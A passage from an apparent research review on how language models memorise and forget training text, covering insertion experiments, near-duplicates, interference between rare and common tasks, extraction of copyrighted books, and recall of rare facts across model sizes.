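The model therefore lost as much between the 100th and 200th updates as between the 1,000th and 2,000th. For exact wording, the constant *a* was 0.20 to 0.26 after identical copies and 0.18 to 0.21 after reworded ones. Identical copies raised the probability more at first, but the model forgot them faster, and the gains from both kinds of copies were similar by the end of the experiment.

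According to the formula, the remaining share of the gain from an exposure reaches zero after a finite time. If exposures are always further apart than that, the model starts again each time and the gains never add up, however long training lasts. Chang and colleagues call the longest gap that still allows learning the learnability threshold. It resembles a threshold frequency, but is measured as the time between exposures. They estimated it by extending the fitted lines, and note that the actual threshold may differ and probably varies between types of facts.

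How far apart repetitions of a fact can be before the model forgets it also depends on the batch size, the number of sequences per update. When Chang and colleagues reduced the batch size from 2,048 to 128, each exposure produced a larger gain, but the gain was estimated to disappear dozens of times sooner, measured in training tokens. Relative frequency alone therefore does not determine whether a model retains a fact.

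The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the smaller one. More pretraining did not increase the gain, although Huang, Yang and Potts found that later checkpoints memorised more. This may be because the ability to memorise improves early in training and then levels off. Huang and colleagues tested checkpoints trained on roughly 2 billion to 170 billion tokens, while Chang and colleagues tested checkpoints trained on 170 billion to 1.5 trillion. The studies also used different measures. A model that already predicts a text well needs a smaller gain to reproduce it, so a later checkpoint could memorise more without gaining more from each exposure.

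### The same copies in five times as much text

*Hubble* tests repetition over whole training runs. Wei and colleagues trained models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. For each combination, they trained one model on web text alone and another on web text with insertions. The inserted texts include passages from books and Wikipedia, biographies, chat logs and questions from tests of language models. To keep the repetition counts accurate, they first removed 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the insertions.

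The short and long runs contained the same copies of the same texts and differed only in the amount of other text. In the long runs, memorisation rose more slowly with the number of copies on nearly every test. Wei and colleagues conclude that memorisation depends on how frequent a text is relative to the size of the training data.

Forgetting between exposures could produce the same result. A text with 16 copies came up about once every 3,000 updates in the short runs and once every 15,000 in the long runs. The text's share of the data fell by the same factor as the gap between exposures grew, so this comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

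Larger models needed fewer copies. The table shows how well a loss-based test distinguished inserted texts from texts of the same kind that the model had not trained on. A score of 0.5 means random guessing and 1 is perfect. All four columns are for models trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Copies | Book passages, 1B model | Book passages, 8B model | Biographies, 1B model | Biographies, 8B model |
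|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For book passages, the larger model, which has about seven times as many parameters, did as well with 16 copies as the smaller one did with 64. The scores for one copy are barely distinguishable from noise, since an 8-billion-parameter model that had trained on none of the insertions scored between 0.49 and 0.55 on the same groups of book passages.

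The shape of the network mattered less. Wei and colleagues compared models with 8, 16 and 32 layers, adjusting the width to keep the number of parameters about the same, and the deeper models memorised only slightly more.

The models had far more capacity than they needed to store the inserted texts. The proportions that Wei and colleagues report imply that each model trained on roughly 45,000 different inserted texts, totalling 4 to 5 million tokens. The vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so each token takes at most about 16 bits to store, and all the texts take at most about 70 million bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, even the smaller model could hold more than 4 billion bits.

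The inserted texts also did not noticeably compete with one another. Wei and colleagues trained separate models with only the copyright-related texts, only the personal information or only the test questions inserted, and each model memorised its inserted texts about as well as the model trained with all three. The competition must therefore come mainly from the web text, as in the earlier experiments that mixed biographies into web text.

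Commercial models train on much more text than these. Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as the longest *Hubble* runs. If memorisation depended only on relative frequency, a text with 64 copies in 500 billion tokens would need about 1,900 copies in 15 trillion to be memorised equally well. But this is a long extrapolation, and nobody has tested it with a matched set of insertions at that scale.

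Each condition in *Hubble* also has only one training run. The groups contain many texts, so the averages for a given model are precise, but these averages do not show how much the results would vary across repeated runs.

### Early copies and late copies

The same number of copies can have very different effects depending on when they appear in training. Wei and colleagues trained six more 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, each with all its insertions in a single half or quarter of training.

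A model trained with the insertions only in the first quarter of the run had not memorised them by the end. A model trained with them only in the last quarter had memorised more than one trained with them spread over the whole run. Results from checkpoints explain the difference, since memorisation of Wikipedia passages with 256 copies rose while the copies were appearing, peaked after the last one, and then declined.

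The learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak during training, so each late copy probably changed the parameters less than an early copy. Late copies still had a stronger effect on the final model, which suggests that the time available for forgetting mattered more than the size of the updates.

*Hubble*'s early texts did not appear again after their quarter of training ended, whereas common text in a real collection keeps appearing, so these results do not mean that a model forgets everything it learns early. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) follows sequences from Pythia's own training data through its checkpoints and reports a lot of memorisation early in training.

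Models may also retain more of the early texts than the tests in *Hubble* detect. Those tests measure a model's outputs and the probabilities it assigns, but Palit and colleagues found, using invented biographies, that a model can store facts it temporarily fails to recall.

### Details that appear equally often

A model may recall one fact from a document but not another, even though both have the same number of exposures. Wei and colleagues tested this with template-based biographies of invented people, each giving a nationality, birthplace, university, birth date, email address, occupation and random identification code.

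When the prompt included the other details of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, including 16 copies of the biography, almost always identified the missing detail. The model did worse when the prompt gave only the name and nationality, especially on details that came later in the biography. For these later details, such a prompt differs more from the text that preceded them in training.

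Email addresses were an exception, because the model could often write them out from a short prompt. The identification code came last in the biography, and the model could write it out when given all the preceding text but not when given only the name, so it must have stored the code without linking it closely enough to the name. Occupations were unusually hard. With a short prompt, the models chose the right one from ten candidates less than half the time, even after training on many copies, though they were nearly perfect on most other details.

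Models gave some correct answers without having memorised them. Models that had never trained on the biographies could often guess a person's nationality from the name. Models that had trained on some of the biographies also predicted unseen ones better, because they had learned the template and which details tend to go together.

When the prompt included all the other details, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on reworded biographies chose the right detail 89% of the time, compared with 100% for a model trained on identical copies. But when the training data contained many copies and the prompt gave only the name, the model trained on reworded biographies did better. Varied wording seems to have strengthened the link between the person and the facts.

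Models trained on reworded versions of multiple-choice exam questions did no better than chance on the original questions.

Memorising an item can make a model worse on similar ones. WinoGrande, a test of common sense, has pairs of nearly identical sentences with opposite answers. Models whose pretraining data included one sentence from each pair did worse on the other sentence than on unrelated questions they had not seen.

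Wei and colleagues found that a book's popularity made little difference to how well models memorised passages from it. They compared books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, with either more than 5,000 downloads or fewer than 100. They expected models to memorise the popular books better because web pages discuss them more. The 1-billion-parameter models showed no noticeable difference, and the 8-billion-parameter models only a slight one.

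This comparison provides little evidence about famous passages that people often quote, because the researchers had removed web documents that overlapped with the inserted text. It suggests that copies of a passage contribute much more to its memorisation than discussion of the book does.

### Copies that are not quite identical

Near-duplicates can make a passage seem rarer than it is. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, tested how much such copies contribute to memorisation. They took an already trained model with 1.3 billion parameters and trained it further on 100 books containing inserted 100-token sequences. Each sequence appeared ten times in one book, either as ten identical copies or as one original and nine altered versions. They then tested how well they could distinguish the originals from similar sequences the model had not seen.

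| What the model trained on | Score (0.5 is guessing) |
|---|---|
| One copy | 0.59 |
| Ten identical copies | 0.90 |
| One original and nine versions with 4 tokens replaced | 0.87 |
| One original and nine versions with 32 tokens replaced | 0.68 |

The altered versions gave about nine tenths of the benefit of identical copies when four tokens were replaced, and about three tenths when 32 were replaced. A model can therefore build up a memory of the original from fragments that several versions share.

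Near-duplicates are common in real data. Shilov and colleagues examined repeated sequences in The Pile, Pythia's training data. Almost 30% of them had at least one near-duplicate that differed by no more than four tokens, and 10% had as many near-duplicates as exact copies. Studies that count only exact copies underestimate how often a model has trained on such a passage. Filters that remove exact repeats can also miss near-duplicates and may leave much of the repetition in place.

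The effect may differ in size in pretraining. Shilov and colleagues trained the model on only six sequences per update and 8.7 million tokens of books in total, so its exposures were much closer together than they usually are in pretraining.

*Hubble* avoids part of this problem by searching for long partial matches as well as whole copies. But unlike ordinary web text, its insertions are always complete, with markers at both ends, and many follow a template. A real notice might share a page with unrelated text, or the end of a training sequence might cut it off.

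### Why other text erases a rare item

Insertion experiments show that models gradually forget inserted text and that larger models retain it better. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues explain both results by the interference they found in their 32-task experiment, where updates for common tasks erased rare features from narrow networks.

Their simplest example has one neuron and two tasks. The neuron's direction makes an angle θ with the direction that solves the common task, and the direction for the rare task is at right angles to that. The losses are

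common task: sin² θ

rare task: cos² θ

With learning rate η, an update for the common task reduces θ by about η sin 2θ, and an update for the rare task increases it by the same amount. If the common task makes up a share *p* of the updates and the rare task a share *q*, the average change per update is

η (*q* − *p*) sin 2θ

This is negative whenever *p* is larger than *q*, so the neuron drifts towards the common task however long training lasts. When θ is small, *G* consecutive updates for the common task multiply θ by about *e*^(−2η*G*). With η = 0.01, a gap of 10 updates leaves 82% of the rare task's trace, and a gap of 100 leaves 14%.

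When a network has two neurons, each can learn one of the tasks. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues observed this in a simulation where the rare task made up 10% of the examples.

With one neuron, the trace of the rare task fades exponentially, whereas Chang and colleagues found slower, logarithmic forgetting in language models. A large network spreads a memory over many directions, and the difference could arise because other text erases the memory much faster in some directions than in others.

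In further experiments, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues made the rarer tasks more complex by spreading their signal over more features. Frequency alone no longer predicted the order of learning, but the utility of the features (frequency times strength) still predicted the loss on each task. A network could keep an extra feature of a rare, complex task before a weaker feature of a more common task.

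### Rare tasks in language models

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues tested this account in language models by inserting artificial tasks into the pretraining of OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Each model trained on up to 210 billion tokens in about 50,000 updates. The researchers chose 100 tokens at random and assigned each a hidden number from 0 to 99.

In the comparison task, an example consists of two of these tokens followed by a third that shows whether the first token's number is smaller. In the addition task, the third token stands for the sum of the two numbers, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more. Each task has 10,000 examples, half for training and half for testing.

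The frequency of the inserted examples ranged from about a thousand per update to one every ten updates. Larger models learned rarer tasks than smaller models did, and each model learned the more common tasks first. Only larger models trained on addition examples often enough showed grokking, the delayed jump in accuracy on held-out examples, on that task.

To check whether the larger models had only learned faster, the researchers plotted the loss on the comparison task against the loss on ordinary text. With about 10 to 100 task examples per update, models of all sizes followed roughly the same curve, and the larger models were only further along it. With one example per update, the small models left the shared curve one after another, and their task loss levelled off while larger models continued to improve. This is evidence that small models fail on rare tasks for reasons other than slow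 learning, at least within this length of training.

Another test kept the overall frequency the same but changed the gaps between insertions. Instead of inserting one example in every update, the researchers inserted 10 every 10 updates, 20 every 20, 50 every 50 or 100 every 100. Short gaps made almost no difference, but long gaps increased the loss on the task. When 100 examples appeared every 100 updates, larger models retained more of what they had learned from them. The timing of exposures therefore has an effect even when their overall frequency is fixed. *Hubble*'s comparison of short and long runs could not separate this effect from that of relative frequency.

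The researchers then looked for interference in the gradients. They picked the neurons in the first MLP layer with the strongest gradients for the comparison task, and calculated the direction in which all 10,000 examples together would change them. They measured how closely each batch's gradient matched this direction using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

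In updates that contained task examples, the average similarity was 0.08 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.04 for the 300-million-parameter model. In the 20-million-parameter model, it varied widely from batch to batch, mainly because of ordinary text. The part of the gradient that came from ordinary text had an average similarity of 0.10 with the task direction there, with a standard deviation of 0.09. In the 1-billion-parameter model, this average was almost exactly zero, with a standard deviation of 0.02.

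In the small model, ordinary text often changed the same neurons along the direction that mattered for the task. This supports the interference account but does not prove it. A positive similarity means that ordinary text, on average, pushed the neurons in a direction that would help with the task, so any damage must come from large swings between batches or from changes in other directions. A stronger test would remove the overlapping part of the gradient during training and check whether the small model then learned the rare task.

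These tasks test the learning of a rule as well as the storage of examples. The 5,000 training answers in the comparison task contain at most 5,000 bits, but they are all determined by the order of the 100 tokens, which takes only about 525 bits to specify. Each example also gives information about the others, so a model can build up the rule from examples it sees only a few times. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that larger models can find the rule because they retain examples for longer.

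The phone number in the boathouse notice does not follow such a rule, so seeing other phone numbers does not help a model recall it. We therefore cannot use how often the comparison task must appear for a model of a given size to learn it to work out how many copies of the notice that model would need.

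## Observation of finished language models: which passages and facts they reproduce

Testing a finished language model requires no training, so researchers can study far larger models than they can in experiments, and they can use naturally occurring text. But nobody assigned the number of copies of each passage at random, so the effect of repetition is hard to separate from the effect of the passage's simplicity or of copies that were not counted. The training data for many models are also secret.

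### Size, repetition and prompt length

In 2022, Carlini and colleagues published the first comprehensive measurements. They tested four GPT-Neo models, with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, on text from The Pile, which all four had trained on. Testing the whole collection would have taken one graphics processor more than 30 years, so they took samples. Because heavily repeated passages are scarce in a random sample, they built their main sample by grouping passages by length and number of copies and drawing 1,000 from each group. Each model received all but the last 50 tokens of a passage and had to produce those 50 exactly.

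Each tenfold increase in model size raised the share of extractable passages by about 19 percentage points. The share also rose with the logarithm of the prompt's length and, between 2 and 900 copies, with the logarithm of the number of times a passage appeared in the training data. The largest model completed 33% of the passages after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65% after 450, so the model reproduces some memorised text only when the prompt is long enough.

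These percentages are high because the sample favours repeated text. In a random sample of 1,000-token passages, the largest GPT-Neo model completed about 7% and the smallest 4%. A GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on other web text, completed 2%. On the main sample, larger GPT-2 models did no better than smaller ones, so general skill at prediction cannot explain why larger GPT-Neo models completed more passages. Carlini and colleagues estimate that at least 1% of The Pile is extractable from the largest GPT-Neo model but not from GPT-2.

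One percent of The Pile is about 3 billion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 6 billion parameters can store about 22 billion bits, or roughly 7 bits for each of these tokens. Many of the tokens belong to copies of the same passages, which the model needs to store only once. The estimate is therefore compatible with the capacities measured on random data.

### Simple text and uncounted copies

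The trend with model size also held in other model families, but the trend with repetition was less regular. T5 models, which learn to restore deleted pieces of text, memorised at least 6.2% of the passages that occurred 138 to 158 times, but less than 5.1% of those that occurred 159 to 196 times. Carlini and colleagues found that the less repeated passages consisted mainly of spaces and other blank characters, which are easy to predict. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports more generally that text with less information per token is easier to memorise. A model can reproduce such text while storing very few bits about it.

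Another error arises when a count misses some copies of a passage. Carlini and colleagues also tested a model whose developers had removed repeated 50-token strings from its training data. It completed 1.2% of the passages that had occurred fewer than 35 times before the removal, while a model trained on the original data completed 3.6%. The removal did not lower the completion rate for passages that had occurred hundreds of times, probably because the filter had missed near-duplicates.

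Even small differences between training collections can have large effects on how much text a model reproduces. The OPT models trained on a deduplicated collection that only partly overlaps with The Pile. An OPT model with 66 billion parameters completed a smaller share of The Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model, which has 125 million. Careful removal of duplicates or the different mix of texts might explain this, but Carlini and colleagues could not tell which without the exact training data.

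Comparing a model with an earlier checkpoint of itself removes part of the problem. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 3 32B on Python functions from a late stage of its training. The model reproduced 1.6% of them almost word for word, but a checkpoint from before that stage reproduced 1.2%. The earlier checkpoint may have trained on near-identical functions, since the tested ones were rewritten versions of public code, or it may have predicted routine code from context.

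Searching for matching text can also miss memorised content. Meeus and colleagues had an AI agent run the original functions and the models' versions on the same inputs. Each of the four models reworded 0.3% to 3.4% of the functions but kept their behaviour, which the comparison model failed to reproduce.

### Twenty models in six families

In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) applied the same test to 20 models with known training data. They sampled 300,000 sequences from each domain, such as GitHub code or Wikipedia, gave the model 32 tokens from each, and checked whether it produced the next 32 exactly. The table shows the largest model in each family. The rates are approximate because they are calculated as if every domain had a full sample.

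| Model | Domains | Sequences reproduced | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder 7B | 21 | 524,708 | 8.3% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 14 | 96,284 | 2.3% |
| OpenLLaMA 13B | 6 | 31,365 | 1.7% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 48 | About 245,000 | 1.7% |
| Pythia 12B | 17 | 10,647 | 0.2% |
| OLMo 1 7B | 19 | 11,287 | 0.2% |

Within each family, the rate rose roughly with the logarithm of model size, as it had for GPT-Neo. Between families, it differed by a factor of up to about 100. StarCoder, which trained only on code, had by far the highest rate. More capable models did not always have higher rates. OLMo 3 had a lower rate than OLMo 2 at the same size, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its larger training set. Because that training set is larger, the lower rate could still amount to more text in total, but we cannot tell from the counts in the table because the researchers sampled more than three times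 as many domains for OLMo 3.

Code, mathematics and other highly structured text made up the largest part of what most models reproduced. The share of ordinary prose rose with model size, for example from 5.5% to 8.6% between the 1-billion and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models and from 21.9% to 28.1% between the smallest and largest OpenLLaMA models. These categories are rough. Structured text for Pythia includes Enron's emails and the proceedings of the European Parliament, and prose for OLMo 2 includes a domain of mixed material.

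The tokens in memorised sequences also tended to be more common than those in sequences the models failed to reproduce. Relative to training set size, the typical token frequency of memorised sequences was similar across all model families except StarCoder. Larger models in a family reproduced sequences with somewhat rarer tokens. But the token frequencies of memorised and unmemorised sequences overlapped widely, with some rare-token sequences memorised and many common-token ones not. The frequencies are approximate because the search tool that supplied them splits text into tokens differently from most of the models.

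Token frequency differs from passage frequency, because a unique sentence can consist entirely of common words. Morris and colleagues found that web texts with rare tokens were the most memorised, but they measured memorisation in stored bits rather than by exact reproduction.

The model got almost none of the 32 tokens right for most sequences and all of them right for a smaller group, with few sequences in between. This gap resembles the sharp cut-off of the allocation rule, under which a network stores an item completely or not at all, but the test exaggerates it. After one wrong token, the model continues from its own mistake and usually gets most of the remaining tokens wrong too.

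### Recited, reconstructed and recollected text

A legal notice with thousands of copies, a list of consecutive numbers and a rare paragraph can all pass the same extraction test. For this reason, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, sorted the sequences that Pythia models reproduce into three categories. They used a public list of every 64-token training sequence whose second half the models reproduce exactly when given the first half. They compared these sequences with a random 3% of The Pile.

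They then trained a separate statistical model for each category to predict which sequences a language model memorises. One input was perplexity, which measures how poorly the language model predicts a text.

| Category | Rule | What made memorisation more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Recitation | At least six copies | Predictable ending, unpredictable opening |
| Reconstruction | Text that repeats or counts upwards in regular steps | Predictable ending |
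| Recollection | Everything else | Predictable ending, unpredictable opening, more copies, no rare tokens |

An unpredictable opening probably helps because it occurs before only one ending, whereas a common opening could lead to many different texts. For regular patterns, a predictable opening does no harm, because it shows the model which pattern to continue.

Copies beyond the fifth made almost no difference to these predictions. This seems to contradict Carlini and colleagues, who found that extraction kept rising up to 900 copies, and the *Hubble* experiments, where researchers set the number of copies themselves. Perplexity may explain the disagreement. Repetition makes a passage easier for the language model to predict, so the number of copies adds little information to a statistical model that already includes perplexity. For the same reason, a predictable ending is partly a result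 of memorisation and cannot simply count as its cause.

Recitation accounted for most of the memorised sequences at every model size. All three categories grew in larger models, but recollection grew fastest, from 4.49% of memorised sequences in the 70-million-parameter model to 11.34% in the 12-billion-parameter model. All the Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order, so neither can explain this change. Regular patterns increased very little because even the smallest models could continue most of them.

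Recollection includes every memorised example that the other two rules don't cover, so its growth does not necessarily mean that larger models memorise rarer text. Many of its examples are legal or religious texts, or code that follows more complicated templates, and these probably have variants elsewhere in the collection. Prashanth and colleagues suspect that the models learn the small differences between such variants, for example between translations of a religious text. Huang, Yang and Potts found that most of the apparently unique passages that a Pythia model could complete followed templates or had near-duplicates. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* applies the same taxonomy to Pythia's training checkpoints.

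### Endings that are likely anyway

Some endings are so common that a model may produce them after many different openings. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, proposed a test for this that needs only the finished model. An ending *s* that follows an opening *p* in the training data counts as memorised if

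*P*(*s* given *p*) > *m* and *P*(*s* given *p*) ÷ *P*(*s*) > *n*

The first condition requires the ending to be extractable within a reasonable number of attempts. The researchers set *m* to 1 in 100 for endings of 4 tokens and 1 in 10,000 for endings of 50. *P*(*s*) is the average probability the model gives the ending after 5,000 openings drawn at random from the training data, so the second condition requires the ending to depend strongly on its own opening. The threshold *n* is the average ratio for stock sentences, such as "I look forward to hearing from you soon", each split into an opening and an ending.

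Suppose a model gives the boathouse phone number a probability of 0.5 after the notice's opening and one in ten million after random text. The ratio is 5 million, so the phone number is closely tied to the notice. If the model gives "United States of America" a probability of 0.2 after one opening and 0.01 on average, the ratio is only 20.

Tiwari and colleagues tested LLaMA and OPT models with up to 13 billion parameters. The extractable 4-token endings were all names of people, places or organisations, and up to 90% of them failed the second condition. In a set of 100-token passages that each occur only once in The Pile, about 40% of the extractable 50-token endings also failed it. Larger models had more endings that passed both conditions, but these were generally a smaller share of the extractable ones.

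Counts of extractable text can therefore greatly overstate memorisation, especially when the target is a short name. Carlini and colleagues' estimate of 1% needs a smaller correction, because it already excludes what GPT-2 can complete. The falling share also means that more text can be extracted from larger models partly because they are better at prediction in general. This fall is compatible with the growing share of recollection in Pythia, because a passage can be rare and still have a predictable ending.

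The exact percentages are uncertain. The ratio ranked 50 passages similarly to counterfactual memorisation measured by leave-one-out training, with a correlation of 0.71. But only 4 to 29 ordinary 50-token endings passed the test, depending on the OPT model and threshold, so trends for long text are based on very few cases.

The published scores may also be on a different scale from the definition. "Leon Jaworski" after "special prosecutor" has a ratio of 3.0. By the definition, the name would be a third as likely after random text, which is hard to believe.

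An ending that fails the test may still depend on stored facts, since a model can name Jaworski only if the name appeared somewhere in its training text. The failure suggests only that the model did not need this particular passage, not that it could work out the name from general patterns.

### Whole books behind a low average

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of individual books a model can reproduce. The researchers tested 14 models with downloadable parameters on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. They picked half of the books at random and chose the rest to include popular titles, obscure titles, and books by authors who were suing Meta.

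They moved a window of 100 tokens through each book in steps of ten characters. At every position, they gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the 50 tokens, each given all the text before it, so it can be calculated in a single run of the model, without repeated sampling. If every token has a probability of 90%, the probability of producing all 50 is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token.

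To check that such probabilities indicate memorisation, the researchers tested Llama models on books published after the models' training. In one 2025 novel, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotes, no ending had a probability as high as 10⁻¹³ percent. Phi 4, which had not trained on whole copyrighted books, reproduced only famous quotations from a book in Books3, including lines from the King James Bible, which it had probably learned from other sources.

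The table shows the share of two books that lies within endings of at least the stated probability.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, 1% | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, 50% | *Sandman Slim*, 1% | *Sandman Slim*, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

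All three models trained on both books. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced only about 0.6% of random sequences from Books3, but it had memorised a few books almost completely, including George Orwell's *1984*. For most of the 200 books, less than 2% of the text reached the 0.1% threshold. Larger models usually reproduce more text, but this can reverse for a single book. At the 50% threshold, Pythia 12B reproduced about twice as much of *Sandman Slim* as Llama 3.1 70B did, though both amounts were tiny.

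The researchers also gave Llama 3.1 70B just the start of the first sentence of *Harry Potter* and let it continue from its own output. They searched for likely sequences and inserted the chapter headings. The result matched the 304-page book almost word for word, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Researchers have extracted training text from commercial systems as well.

For other books, the extractable share depended heavily on the length of the prompt. About 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

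A 70-billion-parameter model has enough capacity to store any single book. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 252 billion bits. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, or about 2.2 million bits uncompressed at eight bits per character, which is less than a hundred-thousandth of that capacity. The book shares this capacity with everything else in the training data, so how often it appears there should matter more than its length.

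The most memorised books were often popular ones, which probably have many copies and quotations online. Models from Meta, Alibaba and Google all reproduced the same two passages of *Beloved*, and Cooper and colleagues confirmed that both contain quotes that appear on many websites. In *Hubble*, popularity itself made little difference, which also suggests that copies are the main cause.

Outside researchers do not know how many copies of a text each company's training data contained. Newer Llama models memorised more of particular books than older Llama models of similar size. Extra copies, more passes through the same text or better training could each explain this, and researchers cannot tell which from the finished models.

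### Facts about common and rare topics

Tests of factual recall can detect stored information that extraction misses. In *Generalization V.s. Memorization*, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2025) compared the probabilities that Pythia models gave to answers with how often related phrases from the question and answer occurred together in The Pile. The two matched most closely for factual questions, which were also the only tasks where the match became closer in larger models. For translation and reasoning, larger models relied less on how often the phrases occurred together.

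Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tested how recall depends on model size and topic. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. An automated system checked whether the references existed and had the right details, and a language model judged their relevance. Because they didn't know how often each topic appeared in the training data, they used the number of publications on it in OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly work, as a proxy.

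For 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the best fit was

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

where *P* is the number of parameters in billions, *S* is the number of publications on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Size and topic together explained about 60% of the variation in quality. According to the formula, a tenfold increase in model size improves recall as much as a topic with about 1,600 times as many publications.

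This ratio does not give the threshold frequency of a fact. A topic with more publications also has more facts to remember, so any one paper may not come up much more often. The models also generated the references themselves, so the sample could be skewed towards the best-known papers.

The citation counts of correctly recalled papers are closer to a measure of single items. The median paper recalled by Llama 3.1 8B had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Larger models therefore recalled papers that were less well known, in line with the PopQA results on popular subjects.

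Even very large models were much weaker on rare topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million publications, but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. Small models often got the form of a reference right but not the facts. Eight of Llama 3.2 1B's nine political science references were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Another small model used the surname Smith in its references on all 24 topics. Similarly, Nichani and colleagues' theory predicts that a network learns what kind of answer fits before it learns the particular answer.

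Smith and colleagues had no access to any model's training data, and the models differed in more than size. Models with the same number of parameters but different training differed in quality by up to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. The study therefore shows that quality is strongly associated with model size and topic frequency, but it cannot separate their effects from those of better data or longer training.

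### Estimating model size from rare facts

If the number of parameters limits storage, the number of rare facts a model knows should indicate its size. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li uses this idea to estimate the size of commercial models whose developers don't disclose it. The test questions cover facts that are hard to work out by reasoning, such as the founding year of a little-known museum. Li measured the accuracy of 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a line relating accuracy to the logarithm of size.

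When Li left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, the estimate was typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5, and 86% of the estimates were within a factor of three. The method is useful only for rough comparisons. For models that often refuse to answer, it gives a lower bound on size, because a refusal looks the same as a missing fact.

For the models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, the total number of parameters predicted factual accuracy better than the number active per token, as one would expect if the inactive parameters also store facts. Newer models did not reproduce detectably more rare facts than older models of the same size, although models of a given size have improved quickly on reasoning tests. Better training methods have apparently done little to increase the number of rare facts a model can store per parameter.

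The choice of questions may make the relationship with size look more regular than it is. Li sorted questions by difficulty using a set of reference models, and discarded any question that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one did not. This removes ambiguous questions, but also real cases in which a smaller model can reproduce a fact that a larger one cannot. Those cases are relevant to which items a network keeps, because differences in training data or in the timing of exposures could produce them.

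## Observation during training: when passages are learned and lost

Tests on a finished model miss passages that it learned and later lost. Researchers can test the same passages on checkpoints saved throughout training to see when the model learned each passage and when other text overwrote it.

### What the final model hides

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) shows, in an experiment with OLMo 2, that the final model can give a misleading picture of forgetting during training. The paper compares a model trained with copies of several thousand documents, inserted at known points, with a model trained without them. At the end of training, early copies had almost as much effect as later ones, as if the model had forgotten nothing.

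Checkpoints saved every 1,000 updates, however, showed that each copy had no effect before its placement, then a sudden large effect that faded as training went on. The earliest copies kept only 21% of their peak effect, compared with 82% for the latest, which had less training after them. The early copies had higher peaks, which roughly offset their longer period of forgetting. These percentages are upper limits, because the first checkpoint after a copy came about 500 updates later on average, when some of the effect had already faded.

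### How fast models learn, and how far they forget

Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (*Memorization Without Overfitting*, 2022) followed models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters through training. They counted a token as memorised if it was the model's top guess given the text before it. On WikiText-103, a collection of about 103 million tokens from Wikipedia, larger models needed fewer passes through the data to get 90% of the training tokens right, even when all models used the same learning rate. Models that fill in hidden words were a partial exception, since the smaller ones reached low accuracy targets sooner.

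The measure includes tokens that a model could have guessed without training on the text. Models rarely get close to 90% of tokens right on new text, so at that target the larger models must have memorised faster. On a collection of 39 billion tokens, however, the researchers could only use lower targets, which the larger models could have reached faster because they are better at predicting text in general.

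To study forgetting, Tirumala and colleagues trained a checkpoint once on a batch of held-out text and then resumed normal training. Accuracy on the batch fell quickly, then more slowly, towards a lower limit they call the forgetting baseline. The baseline was higher in larger models and hardly depended on when the batch appeared. Training on the batch several times in a row raised the baseline by about one percentage point, while spacing the repetitions out made almost no difference.

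This baseline also counts correct guesses, and larger models guess better. Chang and colleagues measured only the improvement over the model's earlier predictions, so the baseline doesn't contradict their fitted lines, which imply that the gain from an exposure eventually disappears. The loss on the batch also kept rising after accuracy levelled off, so the model was still becoming less certain of the text.

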